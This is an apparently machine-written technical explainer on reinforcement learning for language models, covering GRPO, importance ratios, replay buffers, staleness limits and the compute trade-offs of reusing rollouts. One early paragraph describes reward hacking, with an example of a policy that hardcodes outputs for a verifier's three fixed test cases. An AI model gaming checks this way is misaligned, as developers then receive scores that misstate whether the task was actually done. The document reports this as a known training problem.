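# Reusing Old Data in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models: Replay, Mixed Updates, Exploration Collapse and Reward Hacking

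## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and what makes data off-policy

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train it to predict text from a huge corpus, then usually fine-tune it on example answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This stage requires a way to recognise good answers, but doesn't require example solutions for the model to copy.

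The vocabulary of reinforcement learning comes from older work on games and robots. The *policy* is the model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *rollout*, or trajectory, is one complete response, or one complete episode if the model is an agent using tools. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the other terms usually apply to language models: the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token appended. The environment adds no randomness, so all of it comes from the policy. The reward typically arrives once, at the end.

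### One prompt, eight rollouts

For example, a model might receive the prompt "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" and sample eight rollouts, two of which end in the correct answer, 24. A *verifier*, here a short program, extracts the final answer from each rollout and returns a reward of 1 if it is 24 and 0 otherwise. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For tasks that no program can check, such as giving helpful advice, developers use a *reward model*, a network that is trained on comparisons between pairs of responses and outputs a score.

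Either scorer only approximates what the developer wants, so a policy can learn to earn a high score without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. This is called *reward hacking*. For example, if a coding task's verifier runs three fixed test cases, a program that recognises those three inputs and prints the expected outputs gets full marks without solving the task. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek, when training its reasoning model R1, refused to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. The last training stage did use a preference-based reward for general questions, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

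Back to the eight rollouts. A reward of 1 means little until one knows how hard the prompt is, so the algorithm converts rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse a rollout did than expected. Older methods trained a second network, the value model or critic, to supply the expectation. That is expensive. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models in memory for the classic pipeline: policy, reference, reward and value. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

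$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the group size, which is eight. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. So each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Code that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the variance gets +1.62 and −0.54.) The two positive advantages and six negative ones sum to zero.

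The numbers depend heavily on how many rollouts succeed:

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

A rollout has a large effect on the update when it is a rare success or a rare failure within its group. When all eight rollouts receive the same reward, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no learning signal, although generating it took as much compute as any other group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout.

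When each rollout gets a single reward, all its tokens receive the same advantage, so training reinforces even a mistake in the middle of a solution that ends in the correct answer, 24. The method relies on averaging over many groups to cancel out these errors in credit.

### The GRPO objective

The optimiser now has eight rollouts with an advantage attached to each. It changes the weights to increase this quantity, averaged over prompts:

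$$J(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\frac{L_{i,t}}{G\,|o_i|}$$

Each token contributes one term $L_{i,t}$, which depends on a ratio of probabilities $\rho_{i,t}$:

$$L_{i,t}=\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}$$

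Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $q$ the prompt, $o_i$ the $i$-th rollout, $|o_i|$ its length in tokens and $o_{i,t}$ its $t$-th token. The policy being trained is $\pi_\theta$, and the policy that generated the rollouts is $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$. Dividing by $|o_i|$ gives each rollout equal weight, so a token in a long rollout counts for less than one in a short rollout. Several later variants change this weighting.

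The *importance ratio* $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The objective should average over what the current policy would write, but the rollouts came from a slightly earlier policy. The ratio corrects for this by giving more weight to tokens that the current policy favours more than the earlier one did. This correction gets noisier as the two policies drift apart. At the first update after generation, the policies are identical, so every ratio equals 1 and the gradient (leaving aside the KL term) is each token's advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeekMath, no correction is needed.

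*Clipping* removes a token's gradient once its importance ratio leaves a set range. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.20 when the policy generated it. If the token belongs to a correct rollout, training raises its probability until it passes 0.24, where the ratio exceeds 1.2 and the gradient becomes zero. If it belongs to a wrong rollout, the gradient becomes zero once the probability falls below 0.16. The minimum in the formula preserves the gradient when the policy has moved the wrong way, so training can still raise a token from a correct rollout that has fallen to 0.10, or lower one from a wrong rollout that has risen to 0.60. The second token's gradient is multiplied by a ratio of 3, and the formula sets no upper limit on this ratio.

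Both the ratio and the clip come from PPO, an earlier algorithm that *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced so that each sample could be used for more than one update. The standard policy-gradient methods of the time made one update per sample, and repeating updates on the same data often wrecked the policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, repeated updates with neither a clip nor a penalty averaged −0.39. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best alternative, a penalty whose strength is adjusted during training, averaged 0.74. The same failure occurs in language models, but the exact figures don't transfer to them, because one task, the half-cheetah, accounts for the negative average and the networks had two hidden layers of 64 units.

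Values of $\varepsilon$ vary widely. R1's first reinforcement learning stage used $\varepsilon = 10$. Taken literally, this lets a ratio rise to 11 before it is clipped and sets no lower limit, because ratios cannot be negative. DeepSeek's researchers found that a low value cut the gradients of too many tokens and hurt performance, while a high value could make training unstable.

The last term, the *KL penalty*, charges the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. For each token GRPO estimates the distance as

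$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. A token whose probability has halved relative to the reference costs 2 − 0.69 − 1 ≈ 0.31, times the coefficient $\beta$. It is easy to confuse this penalty with clipping, since both hold the policy back. Clipping compares the policy with whatever generated the data, which may be minutes old. The KL penalty compares it with an anchor that stays put for hundreds of updates or for the whole run. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.04 for DeepSeekMath and to 0.001 for R1, where it also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Many recent recipes leave the penalty out. *Reasoning Curriculum* does so expressly to encourage exploration.

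### What the updates do to variety

Each update makes some responses more likely and others less likely. If too much probability concentrates on a few responses, the model stops generating new ones, and the reward signal can only reinforce responses the model generates.

*Policy entropy* measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are: $H=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, summed over possible tokens $a$. If the model splits its probability evenly between "so" and "but", the entropy is 0.69. If it gives "so" 99% and "but" 1%, the entropy is 0.06, and it will rarely sample responses that continue with "but". *Exploration collapse* is the loss of variety in the policy's responses until it no longer finds new solutions. It can happen while the reward curve still looks normal, unlike *training collapse*, which is a sudden and lasting fall in reward or accuracy during a run.

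*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct, and it measures variety through results. Imagine two models tested on 100 problems. The first always solves 50 of them and never solves the rest, while the second solves each problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, so pass@1 alone can't distinguish them. With eight samples per problem, the first model still scores 50%, but the second scores 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%. The second model also gives reinforcement learning far more to learn from.

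Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 dramatically. R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained without any example solutions, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Such gains do not necessarily mean that a model can solve a wider range of problems. In the DeepSeekMath experiments, which tested a 7-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks of school and competition mathematics, training improved the accuracy of a majority vote over $K$ responses but left pass@K unchanged. DeepSeekMath interprets this as evidence that training made correct answers more likely among those the model could already produce.

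### Five ways data becomes off-policy

Data is *on-policy* if the current policy generated it and *off-policy* if any other policy did. A rollout's *behaviour policy* is the policy that generated it. Its *staleness* is the number of model updates between generating the rollout and training on it.

The mildest form of off-policy training is making several updates on one batch. DeepSeek's R1 runs generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them at random into 16 minibatches of 512, and made one update on each. Only the first update used data generated by the current policy, and by the last minibatch the policy was 15 updates newer than the one that had generated the data. Fifteen sixteenths of the data was therefore off-policy by the strict definition, even though each rollout was used only once.

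Most researchers still call such training on-policy, so the number of updates per batch is more informative than the label. Yang and colleagues defend the label by arguing that the importance ratio here corrects only the small drift within one iteration. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, say they use it "loosely", since their baseline generates batches of 128 and updates on 64. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives the whole GRPO family without assuming anything about which policy produced the data.

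Running generation in parallel with training keeps the hardware busy, but as a side effect it also makes the data off-policy. In the simple loop, the trainer sits idle until the slowest rollout finishes. In an asynchronous system, one set of machines generates continuously from a copy of the weights while another set trains. By the time a rollout reaches the trainer, the weights have been updated, and a long response is usually more out of date than a short one.

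In deliberate replay, developers keep past rollouts in a *replay buffer* and draw part of each training batch from it. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) describes a simple version, in which a fraction $\delta$ of each batch is fresh and the rest comes from a buffer that evicts its oldest entries first. The *replay share*, the fraction of the batch that comes from the buffer, is then $1-\delta$. The *replay ratio*, the average number of times each generated rollout is used, is $1/\delta$ once the buffer is running steadily, so a half-fresh batch means two uses per rollout. The denominator of the importance ratio must also change to the probability under the policy that generated that particular rollout, which may be many versions old.

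Replayed data can come from a better policy than the one being trained. *RLEP* (2025) trains a model to convergence, collects its trajectories, and then restarts training from scratch with those trajectories mixed into the fresh ones. Early in the second run, the policy therefore learns from the converged model's trajectories as well as its own.

The behaviour policy can also be a different model. Yan and colleagues put one solution written by DeepSeek-R1 into each group of eight, alongside seven rollouts from the much smaller model they were training. When all seven rollouts fail, the borrowed solution is the only success in the group and provides a learning signal that the rollouts alone would not have given. Staleness has no meaning for such data, because the two models are not separated by a number of updates. The importance ratio is also hard to compute, because the models may split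 text into different tokens and ready-made collections of solutions seldom include the behaviour policy's probabilities, which form the ratio's denominator. Yan and colleagues set the denominator to 1.

Fixed preference pairs are the most off-policy kind of data. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), developers collect pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, before training starts, then train the policy to favour the preferred one. The policy generates no new responses during training, so the gap between the data and what the policy would produce grows as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* isolates the effect of this gap, though with a simpler method than DPO. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, sampled either once from the starting model or repeatedly from the current model as it trained. The two approaches did about equally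 well early in training, but fresh samples did clearly better later. The experiment covers only one small model and two benchmarks, but the timing is consistent with the growing gap causing the difference.

### Experience replay before language models

Reusing old data was routine in reinforcement learning long before anyone applied it to language models. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, credit the idea to Lin in 1992. An agent stores its experiences and presents them to its learning algorithm again, as if they had just happened. Experience is often hard to collect, especially when it involves a crash, so discarding it after one use is wasteful. Even in the early version, the agent replayed only actions that its current policy would still choose with reasonable probability.

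Replay became standard with Deep Q-Networks (DQN), which learned Atari games from raw pixels. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) stored the most recent million frames and trained on random draws of 32. They argued that this let each experience serve for many updates, broke up the correlation between consecutive frames, and damped a feedback loop by averaging over many past policies. In that loop, an agent that currently prefers moving left sees mostly the left side of the screen and trains on that. The system beat all earlier methods on six of seven games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, called replay critical to the success of a larger version released that year, because performance deteriorated severely without it.

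DQN could learn from old data because its training target doesn't depend on which action the old policy took next. Its network estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and trains towards the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A stored experience only has to record accurately what happened when the agent took $a$ in $s$, and that record stays accurate however much the policy has changed since.

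DQN sampled stored experiences uniformly and replayed each one eight times on average. Schaul and colleagues instead sampled experiences more often when their outcomes differed more from the network's predictions, and this beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 games. Uneven sampling introduces a bias, which they corrected with importance weights. The similarly named ratio in GRPO corrects for a change of policy, which is a separate problem.

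Language-model training adopted little of this. PPO and GRPO adjust the policy directly instead of learning values, so their gradient is an average over what the current policy does, and old rollouts enter it only through importance ratios. The value-based approach is hard to apply because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step and a critic is usually a second full-sized model. Reuse was also less necessary, since a language model can answer any prompt again at any time, while a robot has to act in the world to gather data. Yang and colleagues describe the resulting practice of sampling fresh rollouts, taking a few gradient steps and discarding them, which is simple and avoids most of the mismatch between the data and the current policy.

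Longer responses have weakened the economic half of that argument. DeepSeekMath capped its rollouts at 1,024 tokens. Less than a year later, R1-Zero's cap was 32,768, then 65,536 for the last part of the run. The model has to generate these tokens one at a time, and according to *ReFlow* (2026), this long decoding process often dominates rollout generation. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* ranks rollout generation among the most resource-intensive parts of a training step.

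In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved the rollouts of a finished run and fed them back through the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Training generally collapsed. But when they instead fitted the same base model to those rollouts in their original order, including both right and wrong answers, the model recovered the performance of the original run.

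## Deciding whether to reuse old rollouts

Replay reduces the compute needed for each update, because the trainer needs fewer new rollouts, but the model may learn less from each one. If each update takes half the compute but the run needs twice as many updates, replay saves no compute. In *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues (2026) analyzed this trade-off formally and tested it. They argue that good performance does not require fresh data, contrary to common belief, and conclude that strict on-policy sampling is wasteful when generation takes a lot of compute.

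### What an update costs

Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* surveyed sixteen open-source training libraries and found a common design in which generation and training run on separate GPUs, connected by a buffer of rollouts. Without replay, the buffer is a queue that each rollout leaves after one use. Arnal and colleagues change this slightly by having the trainer draw rollouts at random and leave them in the buffer, where it may draw them again until newer ones replace them.

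*RL Experience Replay* (2026), a technical commentary on the paper, compares the compute needed per update with and without replay. Let $C$ be the compute needed to train on one batch and $\mu C$ the compute needed to generate that batch. An update without replay takes $C(1+\mu)$, and the only way to avoid idle machines is to have $\mu$ generating workers for every training worker. With replay, the trainer doesn't have to wait for new rollouts, so the team can choose how to divide workers between generation and training. If $W$ workers generate and $T$ train, an update takes $C(1+W/T)$.

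If a run has eight workers, and having six generate and two train keeps them all busy, then $\mu$ is 3 and an update takes 4 units of compute (with $C=1$). If replay lets one worker move from generating to training, an update takes 1 + 5/3 ≈ 2.67 units, a third less, and the same eight workers make 50% more updates per hour. Replay then saves compute only if the run needs fewer than 4/2.67 = 1.5 times as many updates. This means each update must achieve more than two thirds of what it did before.

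The saving comes from moving the worker. A team that adds replay but keeps six generating and two training still pays 4 units per update. After the move, the trainers consume 1.5 times as much data while the generators supply 5/6 as much, so each rollout gets used 1.8 times on average. That is the replay ratio, $y$, and it gives a general form of the break-even point:

$$\frac{\text{updates with replay}}{\text{updates without}} < \frac{1+\mu}{1+\mu/y}$$

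| Generation's share of compute without replay | Limit at 2 uses per rollout | Limit at 4 uses | Limit at any number of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% ($\mu=1$) | 1.33 | 1.60 | 2 |
| 75% ($\mu=3$) | 1.60 | 2.29 | 4 |
| 80% ($\mu=4$) | 1.67 | 2.50 | 5 |
| 90% ($\mu=9$) | 1.82 | 3.08 | 10 |

Replay can help only a little when generation takes half the compute. Generation usually takes a larger share when training reasoning models. *RL Experience Replay* reports that it takes over 80% of the training budget in some cases, and *ReFlow* reports around 80% of training time.

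### The best replay ratio

The table gives an upper limit on the number of extra updates, but not how many a team will need. Arnal and colleagues give a theoretical estimate of the number needed, based on the compute used and the staleness and diversity of the data.

Suppose at each step the workers add $R$ new rollouts to a buffer holding $N$, and the trainer draws a batch of $B$. Then $x=N/R$ is the number of steps a rollout stays in the buffer, and $y=B/R$ is the replay ratio. An old rollout gives a biased gradient because an earlier policy generated it, and the theory assumes that this bias is at most proportional to how far the weights have moved since. The gradient is also noisy, and its variance grows with the rollout's age. Rollouts in the buffer influence the updates, which influence later rollouts, so the errors of different rollouts are correlated. A constant $\rho$ sets the strength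 of that correlation.

Under these assumptions, and provided the gradient doesn't change too abruptly as the weights move, the theorem shows that training approaches a point where the gradient vanishes, at a speed limited by the noise:

$$\mathcal{V}=\bar\sigma^2(x)\left(\frac{1}{B}+\frac{1}{N}+\frac{\rho}{R}\right)$$

Here $\bar\sigma^2(x)$ is the per-rollout variance when rollouts stay in the buffer for $x$ steps. A larger batch shrinks only the first term inside the brackets. The other two reflect limited diversity in the data. They depend on how much distinct data the buffer holds and how fast new data arrives, so drawing the same rollouts again doesn't shrink them.

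Each step costs $B+\mu R$, counting training on one rollout as one unit. Multiplying noise by cost gives, up to a constant, the compute needed to reach a given precision:

$$\mathcal{J}=\left(\rho+\frac{1}{x}+\frac{1}{y}\right)\left(1+\frac{y}{\mu}\right)\bar\sigma^2(x)$$

For a given $x$, the best replay ratio is the one that minimises this product:

$$y^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{\rho+1/x}}$$

If generation becomes four times as expensive, the best number of uses doubles.

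With $\mu=3$ as before, rollouts kept for 10 steps and $\rho=0.1$, the optimum is $y^*=\sqrt{3/0.2}\approx3.9$ uses per rollout. Without the constant factor $\bar\sigma^2$, $\mathcal{J}$ is 1.60 at one use, 1.17 at two, 1.05 at the optimum and 1.19 at eight. The second use gives almost four fifths of the possible reduction in $\mathcal{J}$, so a team that is unsure of its numbers loses little by stopping at two.

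The best ratio depends heavily on the assumed values. If $\rho$ is 0.8 instead of 0.1, it falls to 1.8, which is also the ratio of the five-and-three split. How long to keep rollouts in the buffer is also a choice, and it depends on how quickly old data becomes less useful. With $\mu=3$ and $\rho=0.1$ again, if the variance grows as $x^{0.2}$, it is best to keep rollouts for about 11 steps and use each 4.0 times. If it grows as $x^{0.4}$, it is best to keep them for about 3 steps and use each 2.7 times.

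The formula for $y^*$ assumes a very large compute budget and a learning rate close to zero. In that limit, the bias from old data vanishes and only the noise remains. At a finite learning rate $\eta$, the theorem requires $2x^2\kappa^2\eta^2\le 1/4$, where $\kappa$ is the constant in the bias assumption, so keeping rollouts twice as long halves the maximum learning rate. Real runs have finite budgets and can't make the learning rate arbitrarily small, so bias affects them too, and the amount of reuse given by the formula is probably too high. The formula is more useful for showing which way the optimum moves than for choosing an exact value.

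### What happened in the experiments

Arnal and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a collection of competition math problems. Replay slightly slowed learning per update but gave better accuracy for the compute used. Larger replay buffers slowed learning further but made training more stable and sometimes raised peak accuracy. Without replay, accuracy often peaked and then collapsed, and replay delayed or prevented the collapse.

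*RL Experience Replay* reports saving up to 40% of inference compute, meaning the compute used for generation, with no loss of accuracy. The five-and-three example fits this description better than another in circulation, which treats the 40% as a saving in total compute. Moving from six-and-two to five-and-three cuts generation per update from 3 units to 1.67, or 44%, so the replay run could make about 8% more updates and still save 40% of generation. Total compute per update falls by only 33%, so saving 40% overall with that split would require 10% fewer updates than the ordinary run, which is hard to reconcile with slower learning per update.

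Replay also raised pass@k for $k$ above 1, by more than it raised pass@1. This fits the paper's finding that replay preserved policy entropy, perhaps because older rollouts keep alternative solutions in the training data. If the result holds generally, measuring only pass@1 underestimates the benefit of replay.

The support for that from elsewhere is mixed. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, trained three sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. One of their baselines merged fresh and stored rollouts into a single pool and drew from it uniformly. Average accuracy hardly differed from ordinary GRPO:

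| Model size | GRPO, accuracy | Uniform replay, accuracy | GRPO, pass@k | Uniform replay, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 11.18 | 11.30 | 21.32 | 21.25 |
| 1.7B | 15.86 | 15.77 | 27.92 | 27.39 |
| 4B | 27.77 | 26.94 | 42.03 | 43.28 |

Five of the six gaps are smaller than both methods' standard deviations across training runs. The exception is pass@k at 4B, where replay led by 1.25 points and the standard deviations were 1.28 for GRPO and 0.68 for replay. So only the largest model shows better pass@k without better accuracy, and the evidence for that is weak.

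Replay saved no generation in this experiment, so its ties with GRPO don't count in its favor. Every step still generated a full fresh batch, and the trainer then processed 50% more rollouts than it did under GRPO. The replay runs therefore used more compute, with no clear gain in accuracy. Yoo and colleagues' own method, which chooses stored rollouts by the size of their advantage, raised average accuracy at all three model sizes, though at 1.7B it scored below GRPO on one of the five benchmarks.

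### Cheaper updates don't guarantee faster training

*ReFlow*, from the University of Hong Kong, Southeast University and Alibaba, makes the same objection from the systems side. The team trained Qwen3-4B on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of mathematics problems, and filled a fixed fraction of each batch with samples from the previous step. Although this is about as mild as replay gets, learning was slower in both steps and time, and final performance was worse. The paper also cites RePO, an earlier replay method that beats GRPO in some cases but adds around 15% to training time because of extra updates on the replayed data.

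*ReFlow* defines overall performance as throughput multiplied by data efficiency, which is equivalent to the break-even calculation. A system that processes data 1.3 times as fast but learns 0.7 times as much from each sample performs 9% worse overall.

Their remedy is to limit replay. Replayed data may fill at most half of a batch, it counts half as much as other data in the loss, and the buffer keeps only rollouts from the current version of the model or the one before. A half-replayed batch then draws only a third of its gradient from replay. The paper justifies this with a short calculation. Let the gradient from unused data have variance $v_F$, and the gradient from replayed data variance $v_R$ and a bias of at most $\Delta$. If replay contributes a share $a$ of the update, the expected squared error is at most

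$$(1-a)^2v_F+a^2(v_R+\Delta^2)$$

Raising $a$ slightly above 0 reduces the first term roughly in proportion to $a$, while the second term grows only with $a^2$. So a small enough amount of replay is always better than discarding the old data.

That is true for a given amount of new data, but the point of replay is to generate less of it. Suppose a full batch of fresh rollouts has variance 1, so half a batch has variance 2. With $v_F=v_R=2$ and $\Delta^2=1$, the best mix has $a=0.4$ and an error bound of 1.2, which is much better than the half batch alone but somewhat worse than the full batch. Whether 1.2 is acceptable depends on how much compute the missing rollouts would have taken. The calculation also assumes that the errors of new and replayed data are uncorrelated, whereas Arnal and colleagues' theory includes a constant for this correlation.

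With these limits in place, *ReFlow* reports throughput between 1.07 and 2.06 times that of existing systems, on models from 4 to 32 billion parameters and up to 128 GPUs. On single-turn mathematics, the advantage shrank as models grew, from 1.56–2.06 times at 8B to 1.19–1.57 times at 32B. Throughput here means the tokens the trainer processes per second, including replayed tokens, so a system can raise it by feeding the trainer old data. Reward plotted against time is better evidence. The 8B model on mathematics and a 4B coding agent both reached rewards comparable to the baselines' in less time. However, these are training rewards, not scores on held-out problems, and the convergence results only cover models up to 14B.

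It is also unclear how much of the gain came from replay, because ReFlow also moves GPUs between generation and training as demand shifts (which takes 6 to 9 seconds on 32 GPUs) and schedules generation adaptively. In one test, adaptive scheduling alone raised generation throughput by 10.4%. But replay plausibly helped reduce trainer idle time. The GPUs training the 8B model sat idle, waiting for rollouts, 55.8% of the time in an existing asynchronous system and 15.5% of the time under ReFlow. Training on old data when the trainer would otherwise be idle takes almost no extra GPU time, so replay breaks even much more easily there than in Arnal and colleagues' model, where the baseline is assumed to keep every machine busy.

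### Reusing old rewards without training on old text

A team can also generate fewer rollouts by reusing only the rewards of old ones in GRPO's comparison within each group. The old rewards then affect the advantages of the fresh rollouts, but the old rollouts stay out of the gradient. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* by generating one, two or four fresh rollouts per prompt and filling the group up to eight with the most recent stored ones. On three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and two mathematics datasets, the accuracy curves overlapped with those of eight fresh rollouts.

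This appears to cut generation by up to a factor of eight and avoid most of the trouble with staleness, since an old reward shifts the average only slightly. But another of their results casts doubt on this. When they trained the Qwen model on one rollout per prompt and used seven *fresh* ones for comparison, it reached 48% on the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, compared with 56% when they trained on all eight. Stale comparisons shouldn't do better than fresh ones, so some other difference between the experiments may explain part of the match. The idea takes little compute to try, but it needs a test on larger models.

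### When reuse is worth trying

For reuse to be worthwhile, generation should take well over half the compute, as it does with long reasoning traces or agents that wait for tools. The team also has to be able to use the compute it saves on generation, either by moving GPUs to training or by giving idle trainers work. If its GPUs can't be reassigned and its trainers are already busy, reuse will mostly give it extra updates to run.

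The model should also be past its first phase of rapid change before replay begins. Yoo and colleagues switch replay off during a brief warm-up so that the buffer can fill and the model can learn basic instruction-following. According to Yang and colleagues, RePO also replays only after a set epoch. The evidence so far suggests starting modestly, with about two uses per rollout and only recent data.

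Teams still need a pilot run against an ordinary baseline on the same hardware, with each system using its own best split of workers. The comparison should plot held-out accuracy, and pass@k if variety matters, against GPU-hours. Plotting against training steps would hide both the compute that replay saves when it works and the compute that methods such as RePO add through extra updates.

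## Measuring how stale the data is and setting a limit

Old rollouts become less useful as the policy changes, so a team that reuses them has to decide when a rollout is too old to train on. This should depend on how far the policy has moved, which importance ratios measure directly, but most systems count the updates since the rollout was generated. As the current policy moves away from the behaviour policy, a few rollouts get very large ratios and most get ratios near zero, so those few largely determine the update. The *effective sample size* (ESS) is the number of fresh rollouts that would give an equally precise estimate.

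### From drift to effective sample size

Write $\pi$ for the current policy, $\mu$ for the behaviour policy and $w=\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ for the importance ratio of a whole response $y$, which is the product of its tokens' ratios. The standard formula for $n$ rollouts generated by $\mu$ is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{n}{1+\mathrm{Var}_\mu[w]}$$

Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a limit that depends only on how far apart the two policies are. The derivation starts from the fact that the ratio averages exactly 1 over the behaviour policy's responses, because the denominator cancels:

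$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]=\sum_y\mu(y)\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}=\sum_y\pi(y)=1$$

The *chi-squared divergence* is the average squared distance between the ratio and 1. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\mu)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[(w-1)^2]=\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]+1=\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]-1$$

A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so $\mathrm{Var}_\mu[w]$ is also $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]-1$. The variance of the importance ratio therefore equals the chi-squared divergence, and the ESS is $n/\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$. (M2PO, a method for training on stale data, limits a version of this second moment directly.)

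The *KL divergence* is the average of $\log w$ over the current policy's responses. One factor of $w$ turns an average over $\mu$ into an average over $\pi$, and an average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality). So

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{\log w}]\ \ge\ e^{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log w]}=e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\mu)}$$

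$$\mathrm{ESS}\ \le\ n\,e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\mu)}$$

Ma and colleagues take a slightly longer route, through the Rényi divergence, to the same bound.

KL divergences add up along a response. If responses are 2,000 tokens long and each token contributes 0.001 on average, the total is 2, and 64 old rollouts are worth at most $64e^{-2}\approx 8.7$, or about 9 fresh ones. At 0.0001 per token the total is 0.2 and the limit is about 52. These are small shifts. A choice between two equally likely tokens has a divergence of 0.001 once the odds reach roughly 52 to 48. But length compounds them:

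| Response length | 64 rollouts, KL of 0.001 per token | 64 rollouts, KL of 0.0001 per token |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | at most 39 | at most 61 |
| 2,000 tokens | at most 9 | at most 52 |
| 8,000 tokens | less than 1 | at most 29 |
| 32,000 tokens | less than 1 | at most 3 |

The true number of equivalent fresh rollouts can be much lower than this upper bound. Suppose every token is a two-way choice whose probabilities have moved from 50:50 to 52.2:47.8. Each token then multiplies $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$ by 1.002, and $1.002^{2000}\approx 54$, so the 64 rollouts are worth about 1.2 fresh ones rather than 9. With a KL divergence of 0.0001 per token, they are worth 43 rather than 52. For small shifts like these, $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$ is roughly the exponential of twice the total KL divergence. The bound can therefore be used to reject data as too stale, but data that passes may still be too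 stale.

GRPO avoids the compounding because it weights each token by that token's ratio alone. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates ESS over the tokens in a batch, where length by itself makes no difference. In the two-way example, the token-level ESS is 99.8% of the batch, while the ESS for whole responses is 1.8%. The drift can still do harm, because a token's ratio corrects for how often the current policy would choose that token after a given prefix, but not for how often it would write that prefix. GRPO accepts this bias in exchange for less noise, and token-level ESS measures only the noise.

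### Why age is only a rough guide

A system deciding whether to admit a rollout usually doesn't have the current policy's probabilities for it yet, so it uses the rollout's age instead. Ma and colleagues sample older rollouts less often because they assume, as a heuristic, that KL divergence grows in proportion to age.

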